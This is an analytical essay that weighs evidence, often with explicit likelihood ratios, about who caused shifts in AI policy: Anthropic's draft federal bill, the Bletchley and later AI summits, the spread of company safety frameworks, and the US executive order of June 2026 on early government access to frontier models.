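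The backlash more plausibly influenced one part of the November essay. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed strongly. In June, the position of Amodei's company was that states should be free to legislate mainly on subjects outside a federal safety law, such as child protection. In November he would let them exceed the federal rules in most areas of safety as well. Critics had attacked the draft hardest on this subject, and the company had already given way on it.

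Rough numbers help separate the two outcomes. The starting range for a company pledge was 5 to 50 per cent. Suppose the chance of finding most of the November programme's proposals in earlier publications is 0.3 if the backlash was necessary for them, and 0.8 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.375, which lowers the range to 2 to 27 per cent. For the statement about states, suppose the chance of a quick concession followed by a stronger position is 0.6 if the backlash was necessary, and 0.15 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the range to 17 to 80 per cent. So the backlash probably did not produce the November programme, but it may well have produced the statement about states.

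An outline of the essay dated before 16 October would narrow both ranges considerably. Critics would lose their best claim if the outline already contained the floor, but that claim would be much stronger if it contained a ceiling that Amodei then removed.

The largest effect of the backlash may have been to keep the draft from becoming a bill. Mowshowitz was troubled that Anthropic had offered the draft to lawmakers as late as September, the month Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Without the leak, a congressional office might have based a bill on the text, and critics would have seen it only after it had sponsors. No document would record a bill that was never introduced, so evidence for this effect would have to come from the offices that received the draft.

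### Which protests people remember

Reversals are easy to find because companies announce them, while failed protests usually end without an announcement. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company paused. In 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing down had made little sense at the time. Suppose critics mount 50 protests against AI companies, and companies change course within three months in five of those cases. If they would have done so in 4 per cent of cases without a protest, two of the five reversals would have happened anyway. An investigator who studies only the five reversals will think protest always works, when it raised the chance of a reversal by six percentage points, from 4 to 10 per cent.

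Small concessions get called victories because campaigners need a result to report and the company wants the story to end. A critic can guard against this by listing the demands before the company replies. Based on Hashim's article, the demands of Anthropic might have been to narrow preemption, make models easier to block, set standards for evaluators and let the Commerce Department update the rules. Cimino clearly promised only part of the first. The list also helps when a company starts from an extreme position, because retreating from a proposal nobody expected to become law will still leave most of the demands unmet.

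Critics can also claim too much credit when a company gives in to an objection it should have expected. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had already called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. Anthropic's staff could therefore have predicted the reaction to their own text. They may have misjudged it or expected to trade the wording away later.

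Employees make it harder to say who applied the pressure. Google's staff used outside pressure once their letter reached the newspapers, but they also had leverage that no outside group had, because Google needed them to keep working. The OpenAI case depended on former employees willing to talk, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up his shares rather than sign. Crediting "public pressure" for either reversal could mislead a campaign group that has no supporters inside the company it wants to change.

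The Anthropic case also required someone with private access. Three people who knew about the company's lobbying spoke to Politico anonymously, and its reporters obtained the draft even though Anthropic had shared it with only a few offices. Advocates who could read a bill over a weekend and explain its flaws then turned the leak into a backlash. They needed the leak to see the text, but Anthropic might have kept the wording if they hadn't attacked it.

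## Worked case: summit declarations and company safety frameworks

Many more people can claim to have shaped a summit declaration than a company's reversal. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Sixteen companies promised frontier safety frameworks at Seoul, but three of them had already written theirs, so the frameworks need a separate explanation from the declarations.

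### How Britain came to host the Bletchley summit

The outcome to explain is Britain's 2023 international summit on severe risks from the most capable AI models, which both the United States and China attended. The summit looked unlikely in March of that year, when the government gave priority to growth in a white paper and called it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit.

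| Date | Step | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | A House of Lords committee proposes a global AI summit in London | British diplomatic aims |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability shock |
| March 2023 | Thousands sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training | Outside pressure |
| April 2023 | The government sets up a £100 million AI taskforce | Advisers in government, and British commercial aims |
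| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Insider work by companies |
| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and company heads publish a one-sentence warning about extinction | Outside pressure, partly from people with private access |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit as he visits Washington | British diplomatic aims |

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), points out that a Lords committee had proposed a London summit five years earlier. The committee wanted the summit to discuss the ethical use of AI, and thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology were "out of kilter with reality". Its report helps to explain why Britain wanted to be the host, but not why the eventual summit was about severe risks.

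Sunak himself credits the meeting on 24 May. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, he told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the three company heads had come to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and brought new risks he would have to deal with. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a forum on AI. Only Sunak can report what he thought that night, but he was speaking three years later, as an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, so he had some reason to remember the companies as far-sighted.

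TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. In this version, Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks himself and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. He also asked why they had signed the warning about extinction, although it did not appear until six days after the meeting. He may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. Ritchie and colleagues give a third version, in which the company heads argued that Britain could lead a summit.

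The joint statement from the day, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), doesn't settle the matter. It records that Sunak and the CEOs discussed "existential threats" and that he thought Britain well placed to lead international talks on AI safety, but it doesn't mention a summit. Officials may have been waiting to announce one in Washington.

Suppose Sunak would tell his story 80 per cent of the time if the meeting was needed for the summit and 40 per cent of the time if it wasn't, and that an account like TIME's would emerge 20 per cent of the time if the meeting was needed and 50 per cent if it wasn't. The likelihood ratios are then 2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.8. This lowers a starting probability of 5 to 50 per cent that the meeting was needed to only 4 to 44 per cent, because the two accounts nearly cancel out. A single email about a summit, dated before 24 May,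 would be stronger evidence than both accounts together.

### Advisers, letters and British interests

Official biographies credit different advisers with the summit. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, Rajkumar "co-created" it as an adviser in the technology department. The UK Government's *Henry De Zoete* credits De Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, with leading the strategy that included it. Both can be right, since Rajkumar worked in the department and De Zoete in Downing Street, but neither biography gives a date for the idea.

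The influence of Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who led the negotiations, is easier to judge. TIME reported that he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. But he told ChinaTalk that he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks, and Bletchley Park described him as recently appointed when it announced that it would host the summit. His diplomacy can explain who came and what they signed, but not the decision to hold a summit. He attributes much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act and that Britain was nimble enough to do it. His account is a little more believable because he could have claimed more credit for himself.

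Sunak also recalls that people inside the British government doubted anyone could organise such an event in six months. If he remembers correctly, the summit probably needed a prime minister who insisted on it.

The open letters mattered more for the argument around the summit than for the decision to hold it. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the March letter in the Commons when he called for companies to prove their systems safe. Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed that letter, later took charge of the taskforce. The UK Government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentioned the extinction warning of the week before, so the warning at least affected how officials presented the summit. But eight days is very little time to conceive a world summit and get it ready to announce in Washington.

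The same press release contains much evidence of commercial motives. Officials boasted that leaving the EU let Britain act faster, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices and that the software company Palantir would base its European AI work in the country. Clifford wrote shortly before the summit that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* also suggested a personal motive, describing "a PM with one eye on his legacy". These motives explain why Britain wanted to host an event, but a trade fair could also have attracted investment. The alarm over ChatGPT and the warnings from people Sunak trusted are still needed to explain the summit's subject.

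This evidence does little to support Leicht's claim that safety advocates persuaded Sunak in repeated meetings. In these accounts, the outsiders who met Sunak ran AI companies. Advocates may have reached him through his advisers, or through company heads who had read their work for years. Any meetings between advocates and Sunak would have been private, so their absence from these accounts is only weak evidence against the claim. If the chance of that absence is 70 per cent when the claim is true and 90 per cent when it is false, the claim's probability falls from 24 per cent to about 20.

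### Four declarations

| Summit | What governments agreed about severe risks | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work on thresholds for severe risks | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); not China |
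| Paris, February 2025 | Very little; the text was mostly about access, sustainability and work | About 60 countries, including China and India; not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Little; secure and trusted AI was one theme among seven | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China |

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the organisers of Bletchley had always expected a limited global agreement and a more substantial one among Western countries. The British government was largely responsible for China's signature. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, and Sunak says that leaving it out would have been the easiest choice. He discussed the invitation with President Biden and senior American officials before going ahead.

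On a visit to Beijing, Clifford found that Chinese researchers sorted the risks into nearly the same categories as posts on effective altruism forums, where much early writing on AI safety appeared. He didn't know whether one had caused the other. If the posts had shaped the researchers' categories, safety writers had influenced the declaration long before anybody drafted it, and records of meetings wouldn't show that influence.

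Critics of the industry may have widened the summit's scope. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that early signs suggested an almost exclusive focus on distant harms and that nearer-term risks were added late. Kak thought the industry had captured the whole conversation, so she had no reason to flatter the organisers. But the American delegation had also pressed for attention to the full range of risks, and its objections would have been harder to ignore than a research group's. Pause AI protesters at the front gate wanted a halt to training more powerful models, but the declaration did not include one.

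The subject changed at the Paris summit, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer recounts. His speech helps explain why the United States didn't sign the summit statement, but not why the statement contained so little about severe risks. Dozens of governments had agreed to the wording by then, and France had named the event the AI Action Summit before the November 2024 US election.

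Britain also refused to sign, but gave almost the opposite reason. Its officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. They may also have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington, though they would probably not have said so publicly.

The Indian government put development first at the New Delhi summit. Sunak, who spoke there, praised the attention to health care, education and agriculture. The summit was also a different kind of event from Bletchley, with 250,000 attendees rather than 250, according to Eastern Eye. The United States signed the declaration this time, which suggests a text with little about safety or regulation was easier for it to accept. American policy on testing models had begun to change by May 2026, too late to affect the declaration.

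### What the change of host reveals

The four summits offer a rough test of how much advocates mattered compared with the host government. The declarations' wording on severe risks survived at Seoul, where Britain was still a co-host, but faded when France and then India took over. Advocates kept working throughout, and the case for discussing severe risks grew stronger as AI models became more capable, so the wording should have held up if advocates had been the main influence.

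Suppose this pattern had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if hosts mostly decided the agenda, and a 15 per cent chance if advocates did. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who started at even odds would now think it 80 per cent likely that hosts mostly decided the agenda.

The test has two weaknesses. By 2025 many governments were more worried about falling behind in AI than they had been in 2023, and this may explain the difference between the declarations better than the change of host does. Advocates could also have worked through a host. If they helped persuade Britain to hold a safety summit, the host's importance at Bletchley was partly their achievement. The comparison is strong evidence only against the idea that advocates could get severe risks into a declaration whatever the host wanted.

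Some of the work governments started at Bletchley depended less on who hosted the next summit. The scientific report on AI risks they commissioned there, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Advocates who helped create a lasting project like this may have achieved more than those who got a sentence into a declaration.

### Who invented safety frameworks, and who spread them

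In a frontier safety framework, a company usually names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and says which safeguards it must have in place before a model reaches them. METR, then called ARC Evals, says it drew up the initial version of what such policies require. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023.

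Sunak and the company heads had already discussed voluntary measures at the May meeting. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists among the subjects for Bletchley the measures that individual organisations should take, and dates the start of formal engagement to early September. Ministers then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, which appeared in late October. In its accompanying guide to good practice, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy.

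That wording suggests that officials took the idea from ARC Evals and Anthropic. But the request and Anthropic's policy date from the same few weeks, so the approaching summit may have led Anthropic to publish sooner. Drafts from the summer of 2023 would show whether the company had already chosen a publication date.

OpenAI followed with a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The idea for these frameworks predated the Seoul commitments, which Ritchie and colleagues write drew on the companies' existing frameworks. OpenAI faced no official deadline and its closest rival had just published a policy, so imitation seems a better explanation in its case. Google DeepMind's publication date suggests that it timed its release for the summit.

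The evidence for government influence is much stronger among the companies that published later. The sixteen signatories at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Thirteen of them had no framework yet. Of these, the South Korean company Naver published one in the summer of 2024, and six more (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose document was a draft) published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit.

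The Seoul deadline is almost certainly why those seven companies published when they did. If each had published on a random day in the 266 between the two summits, the chance of at least six publishing in the last eleven days would be less than one in ten million. Copying one another that February is a possible but less likely explanation, because they had gone without frameworks for more than a year after Anthropic's appeared.

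It is less certain that the companies would never have published frameworks without the Seoul promise. Seven of the thirteen, or 54 per cent, had one by the deadline. If 20 per cent would have had one anyway, the formula 1 − p/q (here 1 − 0.20/0.54) gives a probability of about 0.63 that a given company's framework depended on the promise. But companies that already expected to write a framework were probably more willing to sign, which would make the true probability lower.

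Companies also give up little by making such promises. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), Reich, a former official at the American AI safety institute, argues that voluntary testing agreements serve the companies' own interests. A company can say that somebody else has checked its work, and it may be better protected if a disaster leads to lawsuits. Reich concludes that the White House's 2023 agreement with the companies was not difficult to negotiate, though he did not observe the talks directly. The same motives would have made the Seoul promise easy to accept.

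### Promises made twice, and promises revised

Governments save up announcements for summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, Sunak's main announcement was that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for safety tests. But he had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access", and Perrigo noted at the time that he didn't explain how the new agreement differed. An evaluator should credit the summit only with raising the number of companies from three to nine and adding testing by other governments' institutes. The British AI Safety Institute, which Sunak also presented as a result of the summit, was the existing taskforce with a new name and a permanent role.

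Companies can easily repeat a vague promise because the difficult negotiation over its terms comes later. TIME reports that British officials first asked for the models' weights, the companies refused, and officials later admitted privately that the request had been a mistake. The officials settled for testing through a chat interface, without the companies logging the tests. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. The companies therefore kept the promise in part, on terms they had largely set.

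A similar rule works for safety frameworks. If Google DeepMind had already planned to publish its framework in September 2024, the Seoul summit brought publication forward by four months. If it had planned to publish on 17 May all along, the summit didn't affect whether or when the framework appeared, though a promise to governments may have made it harder to withdraw.

The companies' record on the Seoul promise is mixed. METR's December 2025 count of companies with published safety frameworks included ten of the sixteen original signatories and two other companies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report, and British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise.

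Companies also loosened their written commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on. It kept some commitments and turned others into recommendations for the whole industry.

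Early frameworks were vague, and later ones often described threats and tests in more detail, so not every revision weakened them. Laws in three American states now require large developers to have a framework, so these companies can no longer simply abandon theirs there. But the promise to stop was the strictest part of the original idea, and the first company to make that promise has dropped it. The people who invented frameworks strongly influenced whether companies have them, but had much less influence on what companies will give up to follow them.

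### Verdicts

| Outcome | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain held a summit on severe AI risks in 2023 | Sunak's personal backing, with British ambition and alarm after ChatGPT behind it; company heads contributed | High for Sunak's backing, low for whether the May meeting was needed |
| Safety advocates persuaded Sunak directly | Possible, but the public evidence is thin | Low, about 20 per cent |
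| China signed at Bletchley | British diplomacy and China's own willingness to talk | Moderate to high |
| Severe risks faded from the Paris and New Delhi texts | The hosts' priorities, in a less cautious political climate | Moderate |
| The United States refused to sign at Paris | The new administration's opposition to AI regulation | High |
| Companies began writing safety frameworks | Work by ARC Evals and Anthropic | High for the idea, moderate for the claim that nobody else would soon have had it |
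| Frameworks spread beyond the first three companies | The Seoul promise and its deadline | Very high for the timing, moderate for their existence |
| Companies later weakened some commitments | Competition between them | Moderate |

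## Worked case: the White House order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. He had revoked President Biden's AI order sixteen months earlier, on his first day back in office. Twelve days before signing the June order, he had called off the signing of a nearly identical text. The case is unusually well documented, because the cancelled and signed texts are both public and officials began explaining the cancellation to reporters within hours.

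| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos but doesn't release it to the public |
| Early May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing, and the press reports plans for a new order |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing about three hours before the ceremony |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order |
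| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs a "super intelligence" order and a safety accord with six companies |

Under the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own defences against hackers, and rules out using its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing.

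An evaluator must explain four things: why Trump signed any such order, why he did so in June, why the order was so mild, and why the September accord covered more subjects.

### Would there have been an order without Mythos?

For fifteen months the administration had moved the other way. It renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its officials mocked fears about AI. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. About four weeks later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that White House officials had briefed AI companies on plans to vet new models before release. Platformer gave Mythos as the reason for the change.

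Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues from this sequence that once models can threaten national security, any government has to respond, even one full of people who oppose regulation. Those opponents could hardly have had a more sympathetic administration, and it still acted. If this is right, safety advocates predicted the order but didn't necessarily cause it.

The argument better explains why the government responded at all than why it chose this order. Before Trump signed the order, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Without an order, the government could have kept making such decisions case by case, which would also have been a response. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called that alternative "opaque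 and essentially lawless".

The answer also depends on what the counterfactual removes. If only Mythos had been missing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have caused the same alarm a little later. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Mythos may therefore have affected only the order's date, even if the order would not have happened without models this capable.

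Kahn also reports that the government examined Anthropic's plans to widen access more closely than OpenAI's. This difference is hard to explain only by what the models could do. Officials may have reacted partly to Anthropic's warnings about its own model, or to Anthropic itself, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk earlier that year. Another possible reason is that Mythos came first, since the first shock usually gets the most attention.

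### The framework that came before Mythos

The main evidence against the simple story that Mythos caused the order comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, who said officials had been working on an AI security framework before Mythos appeared. If that framework became the June order, Mythos only sped it up.

The framework was probably a different policy from the June order. Under the framework, the Pentagon would test models that federal, state and local governments were going to use. The June order lets the government examine a model before other organisations get it, whoever the eventual customers are. Axios described the two as parallel efforts. On the day of the cancelled signing, a source told Axios that the White House cyber office, which was developing the framework, was working on AI security initiatives besides the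 order (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

The two policies overlap. Both put a defence agency in charge of testing, since the NSA is part of what the administration calls the Department of War. The order also promises security tools to state and local authorities. The earlier work may therefore have supplied parts of the order without being the reason for it. The source may also have had a motive for saying the plan came before the panic, because an official would rather not present a plan as a reaction to panic.

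### Putting numbers on the capability shock

The claim to test is that Trump would not have signed an order on early access by 2 June if no company had produced a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. All the probabilities in the table are invented. The last column gives ratios a sceptic might prefer.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's ratio |
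|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for a review emerge within about four weeks of Mythos, after 15 months of hostility | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 3 |
| Early access applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.2 |
| A source says a testing framework predated Mythos | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| After the cancellation, company executives argue that ever more powerful models make an order unavoidable | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

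The 0.10 in the first row is somewhat high, which favors the rival explanations. If the plans had been coming anyway, they could have emerged in any of about sixteen four-week periods since Trump took office.

The first set of ratios multiplies to 18 (6 × 2 × 0.75 × 2). Starting from 40 per cent, or odds of 2:3, the odds become 12:1, a probability of 92 per cent. If the earlier framework was the same policy, the third ratio falls to 0.2 and the probability to 76 per cent. If the sceptic is right about everything except the framework, the probability is 64 per cent, and if the sceptic is right about all four rows, it is 32 per cent.

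With a starting probability of 20 per cent instead of 40, the first set of ratios still gives 82 per cent. The probability stays above 50 per cent after any two of the five changes (the four sceptical ratios and the lower starting probability), but some combinations of three bring it below 50. The claim is therefore fairly robust. Evidence about the framework could weaken it most, because the framework row has the largest gap between the two ratios.

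### The officials who shaped it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response to Mythos. The order probably reflects his influence, because it puts his department in charge of forming a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. A technology industry source told Axios that Treasury's expertise for this was unclear, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's role may explain the choice.

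Suppose a Treasury-led clearinghouse was 50 per cent likely if Bessent strongly influenced the order and 5 per cent likely if he didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. But Treasury also deals with banks, whose systems were among those Mythos could expose, so the second figure might be 20 per cent and the ratio only 2.5. Either way, the clearinghouse is better evidence that he shaped the order than that the order would not have existed without him.

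The early-access period has several possible sources. Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball had proposed a similar period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier, who also co-wrote the later article, says only that the order resembles the proposal, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that the proposal influenced the order. Officials could also have taken the idea from CAISI's existing testing of models under voluntary agreements. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes continuity with the testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from companies in 2023.

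### Did safety advocates teach officials how to read Mythos?

For an official who learned in April that a model could break into banks, years of work on AI safety had made government testing an easy response to find. The government already had a testing body, though it had been renamed, and companies were used to sending it their models. A New York Times report quoted by Platformer said the American review might resemble Britain's. The order also provides for measuring a dangerous ability, setting a threshold and applying special arrangements above it, much as a frontier safety framework does. Anthropic, which had published the first of those frameworks, decided to withhold the model.

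There is a good case that officials would have reached the same view without the advocates. Intelligence agencies and the military have long understood hacking, and the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so it could judge the danger for itself. The order's early-access section deals only with cyber risk, although safety advocates had also warned about biological weapons and loss of control. The order also never uses the word "safety", but this is weak evidence, because officials who had ridiculed AI safety would probably have avoided the word even if they were borrowing the idea.

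Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, who still advised him, believed the advocates were involved. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), he said on his podcast in May that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent infrastructure in Washington. But he opposed them and had a reason to exaggerate their power. Charbel-Raphael's list of unexplained successes includes briefing the American administration after the Mythos announcement, but doesn't name who briefed it. A dated briefing paper would be much more useful than either statement.

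Earlier advocacy plausibly made this response quicker and more like existing testing programmes. But the probability is hard to estimate, because doing so means imagining a world without a decade of writing, several institutions and perhaps Anthropic itself.

### The letter from Trump's own side

In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter urging Trump to require testing and approval of powerful models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised it. The letter was outside pressure from people whose votes and audiences Trump needed.

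The letter came too late to have caused the May draft, so it fails a hoop test, unless its organisers had privately pressed the same demands earlier. According to Kahn, officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and the industry had received a summary of it by 19 May.

The letter could still have helped to revive the order after the cancellation. If it did, Trump would probably have given the signatories something, but the final text moved further from what they wanted. Suppose the chance of such a move was 30 per cent if the letter was necessary for the revival and 80 per cent if it wasn't. A starting probability of 20 per cent that the letter was necessary then falls to about 9 per cent.

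General public opinion is harder to rule out as a cause. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* points to the approaching midterm elections and widespread scepticism about AI. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. But the institute published it on 22 May, after Trump had called off the signing. Officials may have known the public mood from other polls, but such knowledge rarely leaves a dated record.

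### The phone call

The evidence for Sacks's intervention is much stronger. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, report that he took part in a review of the order that week and that officials expected him to support it. On Wednesday night he began to worry that a voluntary system might become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff and, according to a senior White House official, "derailed it".

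That official may have preferred to blame Sacks rather than admit that the president had never wanted the order. Another source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't attend at short notice. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared losing America's lead over China, which was also one of Sacks's arguments.

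Accounts conflict over the part other industry leaders played. The Washington Post reported that calls from Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also helped to persuade Trump. Musk and Meta both said the conversations took place only after the decision. Axios put them between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which could be consistent with the denials if Trump decided early on Thursday. Semafor reported that the industry push worked through officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, so others may also have carried the industry's case to him.

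Three reports differently identified who said the order was "just something doomers wanted." Axios attributed the remark to an unnamed source, The Decoder to a government official, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, to Sacks. An evaluator who collected all three reports could easily mistake one person's remark for separate remarks by three people.

Suppose there was a 15 per cent chance (p) that Trump would have cancelled the signing without Sacks's call, and a 60 per cent chance (q) with it. The formula 1 − p/q gives a 75 per cent probability that the call was needed. If Trump's own doubts and the executives' absence raised p to 30 per cent, that probability falls to 50 per cent. The call probably mattered, but the case that it was decisive depends on how close Trump already was to changing his mind.

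### What the twelve days changed

The order came back quickly, partly because of the industry whose objections had helped to stop it. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June. Bessent, Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, attended.

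Those executives had their own reasons to want an order. OpenAI and Anthropic had already favoured the May version, and a written process might be easier to work under than case-by-case decisions about who could use Mythos. Company sources had also told Axios that they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps". Treating "industry" as one party would hide that some companies wanted the order and others didn't.

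Little changed between the texts. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The early-access period fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials the agencies must consult. The second change may have had more to do with a dispute between departments than with companies, because the Commerce Department had been trying to keep its lead role in testing models.

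This comparison also reduces the credit Sacks deserves for those twelve days. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the 30-day period, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, applied only to covered frontier models and contained the ban, so only the 30-day period was new in June. Sacks may have won the other three points earlier, since he had seen the order before the planned signing, but only older drafts could show whether he did.

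The shorter period probably depended on the cancellation. Industry officials had been asking for a 14-day period, but the White House was still about to sign a text with 90 days. The period was eventually cut by 60 days, out of the 76 they wanted removed. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the cancellation was necessary for the cut, and a 50 to 75 per cent chance that Sacks's call was necessary for the cancellation, then there is a 40 to 60 per cent chance that the cut depended on the call through the cancellation. Sacks also took part in the Monday meeting, which gave him a second chance to influence the length of the period.

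### Who said they had won

After the signing, Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The version he had objected to forbade one in the same words. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Cooksey's judgement deserves some weight because it rests on a comparison anyone can repeat, although clients pay BGR to explain who is winning in Washington.

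Transformer likewise wrote that opponents of regulation had lost, while CSIS concluded that accelerationists, who want fast AI development with little regulation, were still in charge. These conclusions mostly address different questions. Transformer is right that Trump did something his administration had spent a year deriding, but he did it as gently as he could, as CSIS says.

Critics of the order disagreed just as sharply. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Sanders was judging what the text requires, while Thierer was worried about what officials might do with it. Neither criticism tells us much about who caused the order, but Thierer's worry is relevant to what happened next.

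### From June to September

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. By mid-October the government still hadn't published it. Conner (2026) nevertheless described a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. If companies can't refuse in practice, the arrangement has become stricter without any change to the text, and Sacks's warning in May was a reasonable forecast. The framework and records of a company that declined to take part would show how voluntary the arrangement is.

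The September documents expanded the policy in a different way. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the "super intelligence" order only replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The accord has more substance, with four layers of control listed in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026): monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

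The accord covers more risks than the June order, extending beyond hacking to biological and chemical threats and the alignment of models. But it is only "morally binding", as Trump put it, so it relies on companies to police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised this preference for working with companies over regulating them. The administration's dislike of regulation seems to have persisted through the events of that summer.

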